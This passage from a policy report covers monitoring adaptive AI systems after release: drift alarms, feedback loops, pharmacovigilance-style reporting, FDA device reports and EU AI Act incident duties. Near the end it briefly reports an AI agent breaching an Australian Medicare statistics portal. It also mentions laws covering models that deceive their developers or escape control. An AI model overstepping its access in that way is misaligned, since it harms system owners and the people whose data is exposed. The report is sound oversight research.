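These results are encouraging for so few cases, but the heart disease figures varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 cases. On hospital records from after 2018, a model's accuracy barely fell, and the method gave few false alarms. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, accuracy fell and the method detected the drop.

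With a limit of 90%, about one check in ten raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. A provider that checked a new version every five hours would get a false alarm about every two days. Disagreement between decision rules also probably can't reveal a bias that they all share. If the hiring tool has learned from recruiters who mark down career gaps, every rule that fits its training data may do the same, and the rules will agree even though they are wrong.

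### When learning hides a decline

Drift measures can miss a gradual change if the provider resets the reference after each update, just as tests of single updates can. Suppose the hiring tool's scores shift over three months from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, then to 30/30/40 and finally to 20/30/50. The stability index, measured against the previous month each time, is 0.063, 0.058 and 0.063, well below the warning level. Measured against the original scores, the index for the last month is 0.55, more than twice the level for a substantial change.

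Learning can also make a model's errors harder to detect. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts to new data as it arrives, without being given correct answers. One method, TENT, changes the model to make its answers more confident. This often helps when images are noisy or blurred, but it can also make the model confidently wrong, and in extreme cases the model gives every image the same label. A monitor that treats low confidence as a sign of error may then miss the failure.

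Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for such models. They keep two things fixed, the original model's error rate and a set of 1,000 images with known labels. After each update they run the new model on those images and work out afresh how much uncertainty signals a likely error. The alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U₀ + ε

where Lₜ is a cautious low estimate of the adapting models' average error so far, U₀ is a cautious high estimate of the original model's error before release, and ε is the increase the provider will tolerate. They usually set ε at five percentage points and allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 20%.

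With severely noisy images, the alarm went off within 25 updates for every adaptation method the researchers tried. It did not go off on satellite photographs for which errors rose but remained within the tolerance. The researchers also made a model learn so fast that it put every image in the same category, and the alarm detected this soon afterwards. It failed with methods that adjust only a model's last layer until the researchers used a warning sign other than uncertainty. A provider needs correct labels for recent data to confirm that its chosen sign works.

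The rule is also slow to detect a rise in errors in systems that have run for years, because Lₜ estimates an average over the system's whole life. Suppose a model makes errors in 10% of cases for 1,000 updates and then in 20%. Its average error doesn't exceed 15% until another 1,000 updates have passed. Starting a new average every month would speed up detection if the provider keeps the original U₀, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

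### When a good warning looks like a mistake

Even accurate records of outcomes can mislead if people act on the system's predictions. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), a study partly by FDA staff, discusses an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return without extra help. Doctors schedule follow-up appointments, which prevent half of those returns. The hospital records only 20, so the algorithm seems to have been right about 20% of the flagged patients instead of 40%. More effective appointments would make it look even less accurate. Feng and colleagues add that the algorithm's predictions that patients will not return can look more reliable than they are.

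The error becomes dangerous when the algorithm retrains on these records. It learns that such patients rarely return and lowers their scores, so they may lose the appointments that were keeping them well.

Predictions can also help cause the outcomes they predict. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give the example of a lender that charges high interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The lender's monitoring would then show the model to be accurate.

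Real declines are hard to interpret for the same reason. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose warnings were right less often over time. Nobody could tell from that trend alone whether the model had deteriorated or staff had become better at preventing what it predicted.

### Comparing with a frozen copy

To separate the effects of learning from changes in the world, a provider can keep a frozen copy of the original system and run it on the same cases for comparison, without acting on its outputs.

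For yes-or-no decisions, this comparison requires correct answers only where the two systems disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose the hiring tool and its frozen copy score 2,000 applications and disagree on 100. Recruiters review only those 100, a twentieth of the total, and find that the current tool was wrong in 70 and the copy in 30. The current tool's error rate is therefore (70 − 30)/2,000, or two percentage points, higher than the copy's.

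Reviewers who see only the cases on which the two systems disagree would miss mistakes the systems share, so the provider also needs to have them review a random sample of the cases on which the systems agree. Without any review, a rising number of disagreements shows only that the system has changed, and the change may be an improvement.

A frozen copy also can't remove the effects of people acting on the current system's output. If doctors follow the current system's warnings, the records show only what happened to patients afterward, not what would have happened if doctors had followed the copy's advice.

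### Withholding predictions from a random group

A provider can learn what would have happened without the system's influence by withholding it from some people at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a hospital treat a small group of patients without using their risk scores, then use this group's records to update the model. A larger group makes the update more accurate, but more patients go without whatever benefit the scores bring. The paper describes how to estimate the best group size and applies the method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

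Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for use before release, in which predictions are random and the researcher checks whether people's outcomes depend on them. If a bad outcome follows one prediction with probability α₀ and the other with probability α₁, the number of people needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

at the usual 5% level. For the hospital patients, with return rates of 40% and 20%, this gives 41 people per group. For rates of 12% and 10%, it gives about 1,880. At these sizes the test would succeed only about half the time, because the formula finds the point at which the expected difference just reaches significance. For an 80% chance of success, the provider would need roughly twice as many. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group did not reveal very small effects.

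The formula assumes that a prediction affects everyone equally. If the prediction helps some people and harms others, the effects may cancel out in the average, and the test could miss both.

The main objection to withheld groups is ethical, since a doctor can't assign palliative care at random to test a prediction of death. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that such groups are difficult to set up for models that predict readmission or death. It also describes CheckerBoard, a method intended to detect drift in a data stream and tell whether the model's own influence caused it. The hospital could compromise by randomising only patients near the threshold for a follow-up appointment, for whom the benefit is most uncertain, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

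Withholding is easier to justify for the hiring tool. The random sample of low-ranked applicants suggested earlier as a remedy for feedback loops would also work here. It gives those applicants a chance they would not otherwise have, and the employer only has to hold some extra interviews.

### Regular human review

Human review needs no experiment and can begin at once. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a safety plan for AI in radiology, suggests that experts check a set percentage of a system's outputs. It treats disagreement with the system as a sign of poor performance, though the expert may sometimes be wrong. For the hiring tool, two recruiters could judge each application separately, so the provider would know how often recruiters disagree with each other.

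The sample should be random. If experts check only the cases that users complain about or that the system marks as uncertain, they will miss confident errors. The provider can also review extra cases from small groups, or cases where the system disagrees with its frozen copy, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the overall error rate.

Reviewers' standards can drift too. Luis and colleagues had four readers at each site accept or reject the AI's reports in ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not rise at one site, but at the other the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each session, which implies an increase from roughly 70% to 83% over ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to trust the tools, or they may have stopped looking as carefully, and without correct diagnoses the researchers could not tell which. No individual reader's chart crossed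 its limit, so the evidence that any one person changed is weak. This is another reason for reviewers to judge cases blind. The provider should also mix in some old cases with known answers to check that the reviewers' standards have not moved.

Any later investigation also depends on the records surviving. The monitoring platform in the British study kept raw data for only 30 days. The researchers tried to extract the second site's data after that, so they could not analyse the inputs or the AI's outputs there.

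## Finding harm through reports, as drug safety does

Monitoring records cover only what someone decided in advance to measure, but people who suffer harm can report problems that nobody expected. Drug regulators have relied on such reports for decades as part of pharmacovigilance, the work of finding, understanding and preventing the side effects of medicines in ordinary use. Pharmacovigilance is a useful precedent for adaptive systems because regulators sometimes act before anyone knows how a medicine causes harm.

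### From a report to a finding

Drug trials are too small to find every side effect. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and leave out many patients who are very young or very old or who have several illnesses. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, then by the rule of three the trial can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

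Once a drug is on sale, patients, carers and health workers can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers must report some of them. A good report includes the dose and batch number, the patient's other medicines, and what happened afterwards. Regulators collect the reports in databases such as the EU's EudraVigilance.

Staff then code each report by translating its description into a standard term. One doctor may write "keeps falling asleep in class" and another "excessive daytime sleepiness", and a count is useful only if both appear under the same term. Most regulators take these terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, or MedDRA.

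Next, analysts search the coded reports for signals. A signal is evidence that a product may be causing a harm, strong enough to justify an investigation but not to prove the link. To validate a signal, reviewers remove duplicate reports, read the originals, and check whether the patients' illnesses or other medicines could explain what happened. This is difficult when reports leave out these details. *Correlation versus Causation?*, which examines reports about the painkiller flupirtine, warns that missing medical histories can distort signals.

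Reviewers also judge how likely it is that the drug caused the harm in each case. They may check whether the problem went away when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge) and came back when the patient took it again (rechallenge). They then put the case into one of six categories, from "certain" to "unassessable".

Finally, researchers use health records to compare people who took the drug with people who did not. Records can also produce signals of possible harm independently of reports. *Standard-based comprehensive detection of adverse drug reaction signals from nursing statements* tested two algorithms on 101 drugs, one using laboratory results and the other nurses' notes. They scored 0.69 and 0.62, respectively, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. These scores suggest that such algorithms can supplement reports but not replace them.

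### Comparing shares of reports

Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't turn reports into a rate. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing a product's reports with those on other products.

| | Reports naming the harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product under review | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other products | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |

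The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

PRR = (30/1,000) / (200/20,000) = 3

A common screening rule is to look more closely at a combination of product and harm if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic is at least 4. The statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 33, so the product meets all three conditions. *OpenVigil FDA* (Böhm, von Hehn and colleagues, 2016) describes a website that lets doctors and pharmacists run this kind of analysis on American drug reports themselves.

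The ratio is 3 whether 10,000 people used the product (1 report for every 333 users) or 10 million did (1 for every 333,333). A ratio of 3 from these 30 reports therefore does not mean that the product is three times as dangerous as others.

The ratio also depends on reports unrelated to the harm. Suppose the product is an app, and a billing error leads 1,000 more users to complain. The share of reports naming the harm falls to 30 in 2,000, the ratio drops to 1.5, and the signal disappears, although the app is as harmful as before. A news story about the harm can raise the ratio by prompting more people to report it. Analysts accept these faults because they use the ratio only to choose what to investigate.

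### Acting before the mechanism is known

Several European countries used the vaccine Pandemrix against swine flu in the winter of 2009–10. In August 2010, Swedish and Finnish authorities announced that they were investigating reports of vaccinated children and teenagers with narcolepsy, a lasting illness that makes people fall asleep uncontrollably. Finland stopped using the vaccine that month.

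Finnish researchers then compared vaccination records with hospital diagnoses for people born from 1991 to 2005. They found 9.0 cases of narcolepsy per 100,000 person-years among the vaccinated and 0.7 among the unvaccinated, a ratio of about 13. Vaccinated children might have seen a doctor sooner than others because of publicity, so the main analysis stopped in mid-August 2010, when the publicity began.

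In July 2011 the European Medicines Agency recommended that people under 20 receive the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix only if they still needed protection against swine flu and the usual seasonal vaccine was unavailable. The agency acted although nobody had established how the vaccine could cause narcolepsy, and scientists still debate the mechanism. Dechallenge, which means stopping a drug to see whether the symptoms improve, was also impossible because a vaccine can't be withdrawn once injected.

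The regulators could act because the vaccine was a fixed product, so cases from different towns and months were evidence about the same thing. Vaccination records showed how many people had received it, and enough young people were unvaccinated to form a comparison group. Narcolepsy is also rare, so a few unexpected cases were enough to make doctors suspicious. If the vaccine had caused a small rise in headaches, probably few people would have reported them.

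The hiring tool's harm is more like the headaches, since rejected applicants don't know they have anything to report. But a patient who receives someone else's medical history from the practice's assistant will know something has gone wrong.

### Algorithmovigilance

Peter Embi, a specialist in medical computing, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for pharmacovigilance applied to algorithms. Embi (2024) defined it in a presentation to a US government advisory committee as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Balendran and colleagues divided the idea into five practices, each with a counterpart in drug safety.

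| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies of more varied patients, with periodic safety reports | Tests at other hospitals and later dates, including effects on staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Reports with dose and batch number | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with its version and the events before the error |
| Standard terms | MedDRA | Shared terms for data, models and how developers evaluate them |
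| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug or giving it again | Reproducing the error, then testing the system's components separately |
| Sharing findings | Leaflets that list side effects by frequency | Similar documents for clinicians and patients, and a public database |

Bhagavathula and Williams (2026), in *Making AI Safety Routine*, write that such proposals have remained largely conceptual. They suggest that each hospital keep a register linking every model version to its uses and to patients' outcomes, and share what it learns with a national repository. This register would supply some of what the Finnish researchers had by showing which patients a given version had affected.

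Some hospitals have begun to build the necessary systems. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Embi works, designed a monitoring platform called VAMOS with the staff who would use it. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) reports that few tools existed for monitoring AI across a whole hospital. Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes the platform as open source and reports that Embi's team is running randomised trials of AI tools, including one meant to prevent blood clots in hospital patients. These trials have a comparison group from the start. Duke Health (2026) describes a programme that makes evaluating and continually monitoring AI part of its normal operations.

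A hospital can misread monitoring results. Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *Proactive AI monitoring in radiology* says its pilot revealed a site where clinicians accepted AI results without enough scrutiny. But Luis and colleagues, who studied the same platform, could not tell whether clinicians had grown careless or learned when to trust the AI.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes meetings about harm involving AI, modelled on those at which doctors discuss cases that went badly. Staff would reconstruct how an AI system contributed to a harm or near miss, without assigning blame. They could discuss a case without first finding a defect, even if the AI's role was "uncertain but plausible". The meetings could uncover failures in how staff use a system, but one hospital would rarely see enough cases to notice a small rise in a common harm.

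### When the product changes every week

Most of these borrowed practices become harder to apply when the product keeps changing.

**Reports need more than a version number.** A drug regulator can use a batch number to identify what a patient took. A version number identifies software in the same way only if all copies of that version behave alike. The medical practice's assistant gives answers that depend on its stored notes, so a report about it should also include the notes it retrieved. Even version numbers can be hard to find. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 20 databases run by medical device regulators around the world and describes incompatible formats and inconsistent links between records and device versions. Those links matter because updates are common. *From model failure to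 system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

**Reporting depends on someone noticing the harm.** *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* says that medical device problems go unreported partly because people don't connect the harm with the device or don't know how to report it. AI can make the first problem worse. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* notes that a model's apparent certainty strongly influences clinicians, so they may be least likely to report its most confident mistakes. If an AI system clears chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody may notice a mistake at the time. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal.

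**Inconsistent vocabulary can distort the reporting ratio.** Suppose one provider codes invented facts as "hallucination", while nearly all the others use "inaccurate output". The first provider's product might have 30 hallucination reports out of 1,000 reports, while the other products have 5 out of 20,000. The reporting ratio would be 120 even if every product invented facts equally often. Ong and colleagues found that the standard names for types of medical device don't include AI-specific terms, so researchers have trouble finding the reports that concern AI.

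Standard codes for device problems exist. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used an international list with 27 top-level categories to sort manufacturers' safety notices. Two researchers working separately agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But a single top-level category covers all software problems, so a regulator could get consistent codes and still not know whether the software had crashed or learned something harmful.

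**Frequent updates split the evidence.** If the 1,000 reports in the earlier example arrived over a year in which the provider released 52 versions, each version would have about 19 reports on average, with fewer than one naming the harm. Even a version three times as harmful as the average would have only about a one-in-four chance of reaching the minimum of three reports naming the harm. Analysts could combine the versions, but then the worst one might not stand out.

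Comparing AI products with one another can also hide a harm they share. If many products use the same underlying model, they may all cause the same harm, so each product's ratio would be close to 1 and none would stand out. A provider can do better by comparing a new version of its product with older ones. It can count how often people used each version, so it can calculate the rate of reports per use instead of relying on the ratio.

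**Causality may be easier to test for AI systems than for drugs.** Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but a provider can rerun a suspect case on a stored copy of the system without risk to anyone. It can also remove the memory, or one source of data, and see whether the error disappears. The copy must match the system as it was when the error occurred, including its memory. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so if an error appears in 2% of answers, the provider would need to repeat the question about 150 times for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

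A provider could also mistake an ordinary update for a successful dechallenge. If complaints stop after an update, the update may have removed the cause, or the users who complained may have stopped using the product.

**Labels go out of date.** European drug information calls a side effect rare if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people. A version of an adaptive AI system that lasts only a week may not get enough use to support such a figure. Balendran and colleagues add that an AI system's performance depends on the clinic's working practices and other computer systems as well as on its patients, so a frequency measured in one hospital may be wrong for another.

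### What American device reports contain

For years, the FDA has collected reports on AI devices in MAUDE, its public database of medical device problems. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may report them.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. Their makers may have been unusually careful about reporting, and the database does not show how often people used them, so the counts don't establish that these products were the most dangerous. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may have been safe or little used, or people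 may not have reported their failures.

None of the reports in Babic and colleagues' sample gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date, compared with 21.9% of reports on medical devices in general. A missing date is a serious problem for a system that changes often, because investigators may be unable to tell which version was in use.

The database sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and 91% of the reports were of malfunctions. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the blood sugar monitor, but neither indicated that the device was involved. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart scan missed a problem, and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

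The categories leave out some of the harms that matter most for adaptive systems. Babic and colleagues describe a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. The estimate may have been reasonable even if the patient is healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it overestimates the risk, and no individual report would reveal this. The database also has no way to report drift.

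Other studies confirm that the reports contain little about how AI models perform. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and judged that AI might have played a part in 108. Another 148 contained too little information to tell. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm. Only 25 of the 266 mainly involved an algorithm's errors. Most concerned equipment that failed to capture any data, such as a scanner that stopped midway.

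These figures can't show that AI models seldom deteriorate, because staff will notice a broken scanner but could easily miss that a model is overlooking slightly more tumours than it did last year. The database could therefore contain many reports of broken scanners and almost none of deteriorating models, even if the models did more harm.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to their training data or to the conditions in which people use the device. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. The proposal is sensible, but it is closer to monitoring than to case reporting, since manufacturers would look for problems that no patient or doctor would report. For a product that changes weekly, each notice to the FDA would cover about 13 versions.

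Ren and colleagues' data suggest that regulators can't rely on reports to find every device that needs correcting. Of 903 AI devices, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. The researchers searched MAUDE and the safety notices published in 18 European countries, and found no entries for 22 of the 43. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some entries.

Reported problems with how people used a device were associated with about three times the risk of recall, although the uncertainty was large (95% interval 0.97 to 10.71). The analysis did not separate reports made before a recall from those made after it, so the recall may have prompted some of the reports.

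Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a case with some similarities to Pandemrix. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In its first three years or so on the market, there were eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. Its maker added AI in 2021, and by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more reports. At least ten people had reportedly been injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused any injuries.

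The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Greater use could explain the whole increase only if surgeons used the system about nine times as often. That is possible for a growing product, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. But the increase is large enough to justify an investigation. The most useful next step would be to count operations with and without the AI software and compare injury rates for similar patients, as the Finnish researchers did for the vaccine. If injuries were much more common with the AI, a regulator would have grounds to consider restricting it, even if nobody could explain the individual errors.

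Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen concerned Medtronic heart monitors that had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain every case fully. Outsiders therefore cannot check its conclusion, a weakness of any system in which manufacturers assess the causes of harm themselves.

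### Collecting reports on chatbots

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these arrangements. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes that hospitals review cases in which clinicians used unapproved chatbots to treat patients, but excludes patients' own use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly for government-run reporting of harm from AI, citing existing systems for vaccines, aircraft and cars.

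Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for chatbot cases and found that public reports have so far captured very little of the probable harm. That monitor relies on news stories, so a reporting form inside the chatbot should capture more. With the user's consent, the form could attach the chatbot's version, the date and any memories the chatbot had retrieved. It would still miss people who were in crisis or who believed bad advice, so the provider would also need to review a random sample of conversations.

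*From model failure to system harm* describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers examined 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had help from a language model, and judged the model's advice actively harmful in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the advice ended up in the final medical notes.

However, harmful advice does not always lead to measurable harm. A later randomised trial of the approach, with 9,691 patients, found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the AI. One possible reason is that clinicians rejected some of the bad advice. People who consult a chatbot on their own have no clinician to do this, so the trial's result may not apply to them.

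## Reporting incidents to authorities

Patients and nurses who report a problem with a medical AI device usually do so voluntarily, but a provider that learns of a serious incident must report it to an authority within days, often before anyone knows the cause. *Article 73* of the AI Act imposes this duty for the same high-risk systems as the monitoring duty, so on the Commission's reading of the postponed dates, it will not apply before December 2027.

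### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an event or malfunction involving an AI system that results, even indirectly, in one of four harms:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

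The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "incident or malfunctioning" broadly. Misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and failure to maintain the performance stated in the technical documentation all count, even if the system has no defect. If the hiring tool's provider had declared that wrongful rejections would stay between 8% and 11%, a rate of 12% would be a malfunction whatever the cause.

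The harm is harder to establish because, under the draft, an infringement of rights is reportable only if it interferes with them significantly and "on a large scale". One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. A hiring tool that had learned to reject women would therefore be reportable, but one that wrongly rejected 2,000 more applicants across all groups probably wouldn't be, because assessing applicants badly does not in itself infringe a law on fundamental rights.

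The same filter would probably exclude the office assistant that showed Patient B one other patient's records, even if the assistant counted as high-risk. The medical practice might still have to report the leak under data protection law, generally within 72 hours. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of rights, since device law separately requires reports of injuries and deaths.

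The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft is unfinished, with an ellipsis where the example for medical devices should be. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice relaying the Commission's plans, still lists the guidance among documents to be developed during 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

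### From the first warning to the full report

Suppose the hiring tool learns from recruiters' decisions, and its provider is a German company with customers across the EU. On 1 March 2028, an employer in Lyon audits the tool's rejections and finds that it turned down 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. The employer suspends the tool and, on 3 March, tells the provider and then the French authority.

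The provider checks its other customers and, by 6 March, has found the same gap in Spain and Italy. When it runs a frozen copy of the original tool on the same applications, the gap disappears. The provider can't tell which update, or which recruiters' decisions, caused the tool to treat women differently.

Article 73 requires a report immediately after the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". Under the European Commission's draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The records show that the tool itself rejected the women, and the frozen copy suggests that the tool's learning was responsible. The report is due on 6 March.

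The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, so the provider might blame the recruiters' prejudice. This argument is weak because the provider chose to train its tool on recruiters' decisions, and some recruiters will predictably be biased.

The article requires the report no later than fifteen days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 16 March if the employer's awareness counts and 18 March if only the provider's does. "Where applicable" probably refers to deployers that have to file the report themselves because they can't reach the provider, but a cautious provider would still report by 16 March.

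The findings in Spain and Italy could shorten the limit to two days. The two-day limit applies to a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The draft adds that the breach must be a serious incident. It describes a collective interest as one that a group of people share. That description fits the rejected women, but the draft's examples are public health, environmental protection and democratic institutions. If fair hiring also counts, two days could become the usual limit for discriminatory software, because providers tend to sell the same system in many countries.

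The two-day limit also applies to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship. If a patient died after an AI system ranked the emergency call as minor and the ambulance came too late, the provider couldn't wait to report until a link seemed likely.

Two days is too short to investigate a learning system properly, so the article allows an incomplete first report, with a complete one to follow. A recent case described in *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) suggests why this matters. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It waited a month, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have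 shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

For the hiring tool, a useful first report would include the versions in use, how many women and men each version had assessed and how many it had rejected in each country, and the result from the frozen copy. It would also state that the cause is unknown and whether the tool is still learning.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must also immediately tell the Commission and the national bodies that protect fundamental rights.

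The provider in this example reports to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred. This year's amendments created a different route for high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a hiring tool built on its provider's own general-purpose model. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of these systems must report to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. The Office must then promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the Irish authority gets the information. Article 75(1a) does not require the Office to tell the French authority, which already has the Lyon employer's account, so the two authorities would have to make contact themselves.

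### Preserving evidence while the system learns

To protect evidence, Article 73 also requires a provider investigating an incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is easy to follow for a system that changes only when an engineer modifies it, but harder for an adaptive system, which keeps changing unless someone stops it.

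Whether ordinary learning breaks the rule depends on interpretation. The article prohibits an "investigation which involves altering the AI system", and a provider could reasonably argue that a tool learning from new applications is not investigating anything. The European Commission's draft reads the rule more broadly, to cover any change that could harm the assessment. Its examples include software updates, overwritten training data, and modified log files or decision-making algorithms. On this reading, a provider that reports an incident and leaves learning switched on may break the rule within hours, even if no one decides to change the system.

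This result is odd because the Act's drafters had learning systems in mind. A recital, reproduced by Springlex (2024), describes monitoring after release as key to dealing with systems that continue to "learn", then covers the duty to report serious incidents. The final guidance could resolve the problem by stating that a provider may let a system keep learning if the provider has stored a complete copy of it.

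The rule could also take effect too late to protect the version that caused the harm, because it governs investigations that follow the report, and a provider may have up to 15 days to report. A provider that releases a version every five hours would replace its model 72 times in that period.

A provider can avoid both problems if an alarm or a serious complaint automatically triggers a snapshot and suspends log deletion. The table shows what the snapshot and logs would need to contain.

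| What to keep | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights and stored memories at the time of the harm | Rerun the case |
| The instructions, filters, thresholds and software around the model | Check whether something other than the model changed |
| The original version and the last one before the harm appeared | Find out when the behaviour began |
| The data and feedback behind each update, in order | Look for what taught the system the behaviour |
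| The time, version, input, output and retrieved memories for each affected use | Match each person harmed to the version that harmed them |

The log should also make tampering visible. A common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. Editing an entry later changes its code, so the codes after it no longer match.

Keeping every version is probably affordable for a large provider. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the 1,750 versions released in a year would fill about 350 terabytes. A smaller company could keep one full copy a week and a record of the updates in between, although retraining from that record may not reproduce each version exactly. If an assistant has memory, its weights may never change while what it remembers about thousands of users does. Its provider could save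 the memories involved in the incident and restrict access to them, since they may contain medical details.

Preserving evidence does not have to delay a correction. The article requires the provider to inform the authorities of a change, but not to wait for their permission. The German company could take its snapshot, notify the authorities and switch the tool off within an hour.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents for the systems the office supervises, under a power the European Union added this year. Such an order can stop further deletion but can't recover a version the provider has already overwritten.

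### How other regimes trigger a report

Other laws count their reporting deadlines from different events. The table compares five regimes by what triggers a report, how soon it is due and what the company has to show. The code of practice is a voluntary EU code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show compliance with the AI Act. Fischer and Presta give the deadlines for the two American states. The crash-reporting order comes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and the table describes the order as amended in June 2025.

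| Regime | Trigger | Deadline | Must the company show a defect or a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No defect; a reasonably likely causal link is enough |
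| California's SB 53 | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No defect, but most of the listed events require harm that resulted from the model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same events as in California | 72 hours | As in California |
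| US crash-reporting order for automated driving | A crash in which the automated system was on at any time in the last 30 seconds before impact | 5 days for serious crashes; a monthly report for lesser ones | Neither |
| EU medical device rules, Article 88 | A statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of lesser incidents or expected side effects, if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk | None in the article | Neither, but the manufacturer must compare the rise with the expected frequency |

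None of the five requires a defect. The state laws have the highest threshold for harm. California defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice to ten million people would not meet that threshold, however many people it harmed in total. Fischer and Presta write that no case so far of an AI system escaping its developer's control has clearly met the threshold in the state laws, including a similar Illinois law that takes effect in January.

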